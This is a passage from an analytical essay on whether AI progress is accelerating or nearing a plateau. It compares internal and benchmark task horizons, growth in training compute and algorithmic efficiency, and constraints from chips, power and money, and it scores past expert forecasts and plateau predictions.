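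If that is right, AI can write most of a company's code without making the company's models improve any faster. This is another reason not to read too much into Anthropic's eightfold rise.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, sounded different a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International reported on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements are compatible. AI could be doing a large part of the work while the pace stays the same, for example if older sources of progress are contributing less. Things may also have changed between October and late November. But "major factor" is not a measurement, so the index is better evidence about pace.

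Google and Anthropic could both be right about themselves. They use different indices and may use AI differently in research, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is roughly what we'd expect if some companies had sped up and others hadn't. But Google assessed itself, while METR is independent of Anthropic.

### Twelve minutes or 27 hours

OpenAI and Google have also published data on how well AI does their employees' own tasks, which can be used to estimate a time horizon for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these internal horizons with benchmark-based ones, both at the 80% success level.

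| Benchmark or forecast | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon inferred from index scores, with models matched | 33 | 41 |
| The original *AI 2027* forecast scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Horizon inferred for the best models on September 1, 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that the famous curves badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

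The largest ratios are probably too high. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on the Epoch index into task lengths, not from a METR measurement. In February, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at a little over an hour. If that horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, it would have reached about four hours by September, or 20 times OpenAI's figure. Other reasonable curves could double METR's 80% horizons, which would raise the ratio to 40. The ratios of 33 and 41 in Naam's matched comparison fit this range much better than 133 does.

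That gap is still very large, but some of it comes from how people define a task's length. METR times people who are new to a task, while a company would naturally think of how long its own staff take. If newcomers take three times as long, a 12-minute job for an employee counts as 36 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap shrinks by a factor of three with no change in what the model can do.

Naam answers three objections in an addendum: that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Outsiders can't check the second because, as Naam complains, Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. The third could matter a lot at the 80% level. Suppose a model fails 15% of a company's tasks regardless of length, perhaps because it lacks access to some system or because the request leaves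 out something essential. It then has to succeed on 94% of the other tasks to succeed on 80% overall. If success declines with task length as gradually as METR's figures imply for GPT-5, these failures cut the 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its original length but shorten the 50% horizon by only about a third.

A company that wants to leave AI unsupervised cares about those failures, whatever their cause. So the low internal horizons help show how much work companies can hand over today, but they don't show that METR's results are wrong for its own tasks. Naam acknowledges that METR understands the gap and has been adding messier tasks.

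Real work can also lag behind the benchmarks while improving at the same pace. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so if internal horizons doubled every 3.6 months too, real work would be about a year and a half behind.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark curves predicted. This is the part of the critique most relevant to acceleration, and its evidence comes from work that people actually wanted done. But four months is a short period, and employees don't give AI the same tasks all year. When a model gets better, they give it harder and vaguer jobs, so its success rate can stay flat while it does more. Rerunning a fixed sample of old requests with every new model would separate changes in the model's ability from changes in the tasks.

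### Why the 2010s have no such record

Companies also used narrow systems for real work, and some kept records. Tradeshift, for example, got a count of CloudScan's errors in everyday use from customers' corrections. Someone could also have timed clerks with and without the system, much as METR timed programmers.

But that trial would have measured how much one product sped up invoice entry. A photo classifier would have needed a separate trial with different workers, and there is no obvious way to combine the time saved on the two tasks into a measure of how fast AI as a whole was improving.

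Epoch's test could not have measured progress in earlier AI systems, because it only works on systems that can accept an assignment in words. Neither AlexNet nor CloudScan could have attempted any of its 11 tasks. The best image classifiers of 2012 and 2017 would both have scored zero, although the ImageNet error rate fell from 16% to 2% between those years.

Image classifiers couldn't write the code for their successors, so there was little AI contribution to AI research to measure. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, a year after GPT-4. METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled in speed compares two recent periods, both with general models, so it can't show how either compares with the AlexNet years.

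## Growth in computing, data and algorithms, and the case for a plateau

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is one of the few measures that apply to both AlexNet and the models of 2026, because an operation counts the same whether the model labels photographs or writes software.

Compute also matters for judging what happens next. To extend a chart of AI test scores into the future, you need to know what went into the models and how long that can keep growing, and the chart doesn't show either. Suppose two bakeries double their output every year, one by doubling its ovens and the other by finding faster methods. Their output charts are identical, but the first bakery will stop growing when it can't pay for more ovens.

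### A billion times AlexNet

The estimates below come from Epoch AI, and the last column divides each one by AlexNet's.

| Model | Date | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | December 2015 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 21 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 660,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 billion |

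In mid-2026, xAI's training run for Grok 4 was still the largest that Epoch AI knew of. Outsiders often can't find out how much compute a model used, so there may well have been larger runs.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before. The product of these two rates, about 5.2, roughly matches the yearly growth in compute.

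Training compute grew about this fast in the years of narrow models too. It rose about 5.7-fold a year between AlexNet and GPT-3, and about 4.2-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Those rates depend on which models you pick as endpoints, but they give no sign that growth in training compute sped up around 2024, when test scores began rising faster, so something else must explain most of that change.

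### What a lower loss costs

When developers train a network to predict text, more compute lowers its loss, the average penalty for its predictions. The loss falls along a curve called a power law:

L = E + k / C^γ

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and k and γ are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove, because the start of a sentence doesn't fully determine how it continues. The other term, k / C^γ, is the reducible loss. Halving it requires 2^(1/γ) times as much compute.

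Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent γ of 0.093 for small Transformers. Halving the reducible loss then takes

2^(1/0.093) ≈ 1,700

times as much compute. They put the irreducible loss at 1.9, so a model with a loss of 2.9 has a reducible loss of 1.0. Training with 1,700 times the compute would bring the total down to 2.4, and another factor of 1,700 would bring it to 2.15. The typical probability that the model gives to the actual next word (or piece of a word) would rise from 5.5% to 9% and then to 12%. The most it could ever reach is 15%.

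At fivefold growth a year, one halving takes 4.6 years. If the largest training run instead grew each year by the size of today's largest, the halving would take about 1,700 years. These figures depend heavily on the exponent. DeepMind researchers, using different data and a different way of splitting text into pieces, got an exponent of 0.154. With that exponent, a halving requires 90 times the compute and takes 2.8 years at fivefold growth.

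The power law doesn't imply a coming plateau, though people often take it as proof of one. As long as compute grows by a constant percentage each year, the reducible loss also falls by a constant percentage each year. Keeping that pace requires enormous growth in compute. The law also describes how well a model predicts text, and a model can become much more useful with little change in loss, as with GPT-4o and o3.

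### The same result with less compute

GoogLeNet won the 2014 ImageNet contest with about an eighth of the training compute of VGG-16, a network published the same month. Better methods can reduce the compute needed for a fixed result, so researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly that amount falls.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, that compute had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months.

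But Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) pointed out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress depends on the performance target. Early networks could reach an easy target with slightly more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. They might never have reached a hard target, however much compute they used, which makes the saving look enormous. Changing the target could change the estimated pace about tenfold.

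Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a formula to the accuracy, compute, training data and dates of many image models. They estimated that better methods halved the compute required every nine months, with an uncertainty interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed about 65% of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to better methods and 35% to more compute. For the gain from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a later image model from Google, they attributed about 44% each to methods and compute, and the rest to more data.

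*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. Growth in compute contributed even more to the improvement in performance than better methods did.

A halving every eight months amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction in compute over the period, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where it came from. They took a small modern Transformer, removed its innovations and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the changes they tested reduced compute only 7.9-fold, even including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements that Gundlach's team hadn't tested still gave a total of less than 100-fold.

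Most of the missing savings seem to appear only in large models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 2023 levels of training compute and got a total saving of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that saving comes from the switch to the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers split compute between a larger network and more text.

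Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue for years without any new inventions. The Transformer dates from 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as companies trained larger models. The measured pace also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which run only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers because they are always twice as efficient as those.

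The extrapolation is long, since the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations and the 2023 budget was over 100,000 times larger. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 language study, called the extrapolation heroic in an Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026 but took the basic finding seriously. He also conceded that his study had wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which might have made progress look up to nine times too fast.

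Ho's own best guess was a tenfold saving a year, much higher than his earlier estimate. It covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, and he thinks much of the saving comes from better data. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% as much training compute.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an even higher figure. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability level falls. Distillation probably helps more with matching an existing level than with building the first model at a new one.

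| Estimate | What it covers | Compute saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, at the scale of each year's models | 2.1-fold |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All training, 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
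| MIRI | Catching up to an existing level | 60-fold |

The rise down the last column could come entirely from the change in what is measured, rather than from an acceleration. The estimates for vision and language are about the same, but their intervals are wide enough to allow for a large difference in either direction.

### Why progress might level off

The argument for a plateau is much stronger when it is based on inputs rather than flattening test scores. Fivefold growth a year can't continue for long, and it is due to reach several limits within a few years of each other.

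Money is one limit on growth in computing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion at a yearly rate, and that this spending grows fourfold a year. At that pace, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year in three years. AI companies' total capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion a year.

Chip supply is another limit on growth. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. The computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the three companies started at 25%, and their use grew fourfold a year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, their share would be 40% in 2026, 64% in 2027 and more than 100% in 2028. Epoch AI expects the leading companies' growth to depend much more directly on total chip production within a few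 years.

Electricity will probably be the first limit on the size of a single training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, enough to power roughly nine million American homes.

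A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. If compute grows fivefold a year, companies would reach that scale in spring 2029. With a scaling exponent of 0.093, the extra compute would cut the reducible loss by only 43%.

Developers have also made training runs longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because longer runs would not make economic sense. To keep compute growing at the same pace after that, companies would have to add chips even faster.

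Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) projected in *Will we run out of data?* that models would be using the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Reinforcement learning helped companies get around some of these limits, but part of its gain may be impossible to repeat. If a developer spends 99 units of compute on text prediction and 1 on reinforcement learning, multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 100 to 109. A second tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third to 1,099, more than five times the previous total. The first steps add relatively little compute because reinforcement learning starts as such a small share. If the faster progress since 2024 came mostly from those steps, it should fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute.

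Better algorithms might not make up for slower growth in compute either. If most algorithmic gains appear only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues think, a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

Slower growth in training compute would not mean a plateau. If compute grew only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5-fold a year, progress from added compute would continue at a bit more than half its present speed, and halving the reducible loss would take about eight years instead of 4.6.

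### How good the replies are

One reply is that the limits are real but not yet close. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) argues that the trends in compute, investment, data, chips and energy can feasibly continue until 2030. It names a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown. Some of the new computing capacity is already under construction. The largest known data centre has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

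New training methods can also raise capability without a larger training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores about 12 points higher on Epoch's capability index. This is strong evidence that progress doesn't have to stop when training runs stop growing. It is weaker evidence about the long run, since a one-time gain from reinforcement learning that took little compute would produce the same result. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

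The data limit looks easier to overcome than the others. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers could get around it with text written by models, data from other fields or methods that learn more from each example. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration without stopping it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code also depends more on checkable problems than on new human text.

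Running models is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about a threefold drop. This partly answers a complaint in *Large language models are not improving exponentially* that better scores come from spending more on each answer. On a set of pencil puzzles, the top model, GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt, while GPT-5.1 at a medium setting cost 28 cents. If prices keep falling five- to tenfold a year, GPT-5.4's performance would cost about 80 cents to $1.60 per attempt a year later. Lower prices let more people use an existing ability and let agents make more attempts at a problem, but they don't guarantee that the best possible result will keep improving.

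The most important reply to the case for a plateau is that AI now does some of the research. Lorica reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz writes that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. Better models do more research work, more research work produces more total research progress, and that progress produces better models. Compute could limit the middle step, because researchers need it to run experiments. Some economists had argued that extra labour would make little difference unless compute grew faster too. Davidson thinks Anthropic's roughly doubled pace rules out that strong view, but not the view that compute becomes a bottleneck later, which he always found more plausible. He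 concludes that the outcome is still uncertain.

The loop can speed up without more compute if doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, because each round of improvement then makes the next one faster. If efficiency less than doubles, the rounds get weaker and the acceleration gradually stops. Ho reports that published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

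METR's finding is compatible with the plateau argument because METR looked one year ahead, to late 2027, while the limits on chips and power would mostly start to matter between 2028 and 2030. A company could speed up through 2027 and still slow down sharply afterwards. The disagreement is about whether AI researchers would find ways around those limits before reaching them, and nobody has measured that.

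### Two curves with different ceilings

The capability curve alone can't show whether progress is levelling off, so we also need to examine growth in computing, data and algorithms.

Take two S-curves that both start at 1 and would double in every period if nothing held them back. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After t periods, a curve with ceiling K stands at

y = K × 2ᵗ / (K − 1 + 2ᵗ)

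| Initial doubling times | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

After three doubling times the two S-curves differ by about 6%, though one has a ceiling ten times as high. No capability measure is precise enough to detect that difference. Leaving out the public tasks cut METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, so even the gap after five doubling times could easily be measurement error. After seven, the higher curve is at twice the level of the lower one, which would be hard to miss, but by then the lower curve has passed its steepest point, at 50, and is slowing down.

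Evidence about chips, power and money is more useful than the shape of the curve, because it at least suggests when growth might slow.

The ceiling can also move. Suppose that after five doubling times, when the lower curve is at 24, someone finds a training method that raises its ceiling from 100 to 1,000. After ten doubling times the curve would reach about 445 instead of 91, and no one could have predicted this from the first five.

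## Forecasts made in advance and what happened

Anyone who writes a timeline of AI today knows which projects worked and can leave out the promises that stalled. Leaving them out makes progress look faster and smoother than it was. The two lists below cover the same years, and both are accurate.

| Success | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AlexNet labels photographs (2012) | ImageNet scores are about as high as its faulty labels allow |
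| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go (2016) | Go programs are far stronger than any professional |
| DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins (2020) | Biologists have a free database of over 200 million predicted shapes |
| Codex writes short functions (2021) | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies |

| Promise | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| IBM's Watson will help doctors choose cancer treatments (2013) | IBM sold Watson's health data and software in 2022 |
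| AI will outperform radiologists within five years (2016) | Hospitals still hire and train radiologists |
| Cars will soon drive themselves anywhere (2015 onwards) | Driverless taxis serve some cities |
| AI agents will join the workforce (2025) | Agents write a lot of software but can't yet replace a typical employee |

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts that year. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and most approved AI systems look for one or a few conditions.

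How well forecasts of driverless cars have held up depends on the forecast. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 2018 survey on how likely it was that there would be level-four cars, which need no driver within a certain area, by the end of 2019, and level-five cars, which need no driver anywhere, by the end of 2021. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and Fortune reported in November 2026 that they were giving over half a million rides a week. But California had just barred them from its freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and nobody sells a level-five car. In a comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader complains that Elon Musk has promised full autonomy within about a year nearly every year since 2015.

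A list of failed forecasts can be just as selective. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one of five settled predictions as correct, the one about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But it tracks "the loudest public predictions", which are often the most extreme. Milestones fixed in advance avoid both problems, as long as someone scores all of them.

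### What AI researchers expected

The best-known forecasts come from three surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first, from 2016. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) repeated most of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, from autumn 2023, which covered six conferences and journals instead of two.

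All three surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked other respondents a similar question about every occupation. The table shows the years by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
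| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

From 2016 to 2022, a period that included GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forecast date for every task moved only about two years earlier. It then moved 13 years earlier in the single year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. AI Impacts described the change from 2016 to 2022 as a timeline about eight years shorter because the years still to go fell from 45 to 37, a drop that includes the six years that had passed.

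The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents expected machines that can do every job about 70 years later than machines that can do every task, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They also asked half the respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by certain years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second group's.

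The gap between answers to the two wordings is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. But both surveys mixed the two wordings equally, so wording can't explain the shift. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the previous survey's 37 years.

In a 2019 survey, by contrast, people who had also answered in 2016 gave a later date for the general milestone, 2076 instead of 2062 (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, at least 15 years sooner than the 2016 survey had suggested. AI Impacts warns that the 2019 survey changed many questions, including the definition of the general milestone, so the slip may not be real. An easier definition can also bring the date forward. In a survey from 2012 and 2013 (Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*), the machine only had to do most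 jobs as well as a typical person, and experts gave even odds of that by 2040 to 2050.

In the 2016 survey, about two thirds of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and about a tenth said it had been faster in the first half. Most respondents in 2023 also thought progress had sped up. Both groups may have been right, but researchers already believed progress was accelerating well before the current models existed, so such a belief is weak evidence that something changed in 2024.

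### Scoring the milestones

The 2016 survey is more useful for its 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a pop hit. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could reach it within a year. The table gives the year by which respondents thought each listed milestone had a 50% chance of being feasible.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python algorithms from a description and examples | 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
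| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Probably met in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Met in 2025, on the previous year's problems |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | At least partly met in 2026 |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |

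The Python verdict and the last two are from Levermore (2023), who scored all 32 milestones. Levermore counted the essay milestone as not yet met, but a month later GPT-4 earned the top grade on an American high-school history exam that includes essays. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. The proof is easily good enough for a top journal, but the milestone also requires the system to choose its own theorems and to produce such proofs routinely.

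Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met by February 2023, compared with the roughly nine implied by the researchers' forecasts. Levermore also scored the forecasts using the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the milestone was met and 0 if it wasn't. The researchers scored 0.21, and would have done worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times as fast (0.29). So by early 2023, AI had progressed about as fast overall as they had expected.

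The researchers were much worse at picking which milestones would come first. They scored 0.21, the same as someone who gave all 32 milestones a 31% chance. Levermore's method rounded many forecasts down, which made the researchers look somewhat worse than they were. Their errors followed a clear pattern, with text and code milestones coming sooner than expected and games and robotics milestones coming later.

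Scorers can disagree about whether a fixed milestone has been met. The survey asked when AI would beat professional game testers at all Atari games. *Atari early* counted this as met earlier than forecast, after DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human baseline on the 57 games in the standard benchmark. Levermore, writing later, marked it as not met.

Forecast errors in mathematics have grown since 2023. Respondents that year expected it to take 22 years before AI could prove publishable theorems and 27 years, until 2050, before it could solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI in November 2026. The survey required AI to work without further human input, so the milestone may not be fully met, but the forecast still looks far too slow. The same respondents expected robots to be able to wire a new house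 ten years before AI solved such a problem, but there is no sign yet of robots that can do this.

Grace and colleagues found that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. The dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

### Contests and forecasting panels

Surveys like these take years to score. Forecasts of benchmark results can be scored within months, and some offer prizes for accuracy.

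In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on several AI benchmarks for June 2022. One was MATH, the set of school competition problems, on which the best model then scored about 7%. Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from law to medicine. The third in the table measures how accurately image classifiers label pictures altered slightly to fool them. Steinhardt published the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

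| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Resisting altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, where they had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025, but they overestimated progress on altered images.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with experts in several fields and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). When the institute scored the near-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. Across four AI questions, the superforecasters had given the actual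 results an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

The institute's later panels made similar errors. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than expected. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models could score lower.

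The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours in April, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as the 50% horizon did, it passed all three forecasts by early September.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in one survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is therefore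 little help in deciding whose forecast for 2035 to believe.

### Two forecasters who corrected too far

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year.

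Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. No model had passed 24 hours yet. But with ten months of the year left, Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

In November METR found that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. That is well above Cotra's January forecast and well below the February one. METR had changed its tasks by then, so neither comparison is exact.

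Ryan Greenblatt initially overestimated the pace of progress. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a time horizon of just over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance that AI could do all AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Greenblatt also predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years.

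Opus 4.6 reached the eight-hour horizon about six months later than first forecast. The corrected forecast, a doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's level, would have given about 15 hours by November 2026, or 24 using METR's revised estimate for GPT-5. The actual figure was about 40 hours, though the change of tasks may explain part of the difference.

Cotra and Greenblatt both gave numerical forecasts and then said publicly that they had been wrong, which is unusual and useful. Their records also suggest that one surprising model is a poor reason to change a forecast by much, since Opus 4.6 led Cotra to expect progress that was too fast and GPT-5 led Greenblatt to expect progress that was too slow.

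Anthropic predicted that what it calls powerful AI, systems that outperform leading experts in most fields, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt's forecast, which is still open, puts the chance of that at around 6% (Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*).

### When people announced a plateau

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger networks and more data would not by themselves produce reliable reasoning or truthful answers, and that AI needed to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He gave no score or date at which progress would stop, so the forecast can't be strictly judged right or wrong.

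The title was wrong about the pace of progress. The jump on MATH came within four months, and GPT-4 came within a year. The complaint about reliability has held up much better, since models still invent facts. Besides enlarging their models, companies added reinforcement learning and tools, but these systems still use deep learning.

A few months later Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on five things Marcus said AI would not be able to do in 2029. They included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five. By November 2026 Anthropic's models had converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into such a form, so the mathematics condition looks close to met. No robot can yet cook competently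 in an unfamiliar kitchen, and there are three years left.

The next claims, in November 2024, were narrower. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, another of AlexNet's creators, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. These claims were largely right about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 138 on Epoch's capability index, only slightly above the 136 for o1-preview, released five months earlier.

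But many people took the news to mean that AI as a whole was levelling off, and within weeks they were proved wrong. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that the o3 results OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 were well beyond what people had expected, although the version it later released was less impressive. The released version scores 149 on the same index.

GPT-5's release in August 2025 renewed debate about the pace of progress. Wildeford thought that most improvements since GPT-4 had been incremental, apart from o1 and o3. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan went further and treated GPT-5 as evidence that human-level AI was not close. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* replied that one model couldn't rule out human-level AI arriving soon, but also doubted Anthropic's very early date. Newport made the more moderate prediction that, if the sceptics were right, AI tools would improve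 steadily but gradually over the next few years, though programming might change dramatically.

Over the following 15 months, the top score on Epoch's index rose from GPT-5's 150 to 174, or about 19 points a year. Anyone who expected a plateau on that measure was wrong. Newport was right about programming, but "gradual" is too vague to score. Obegi claimed in February 2026 that the intelligence of agents would not improve much more. That forecast also did badly, because the index has risen 19 points since Opus 4.6 came out that month.

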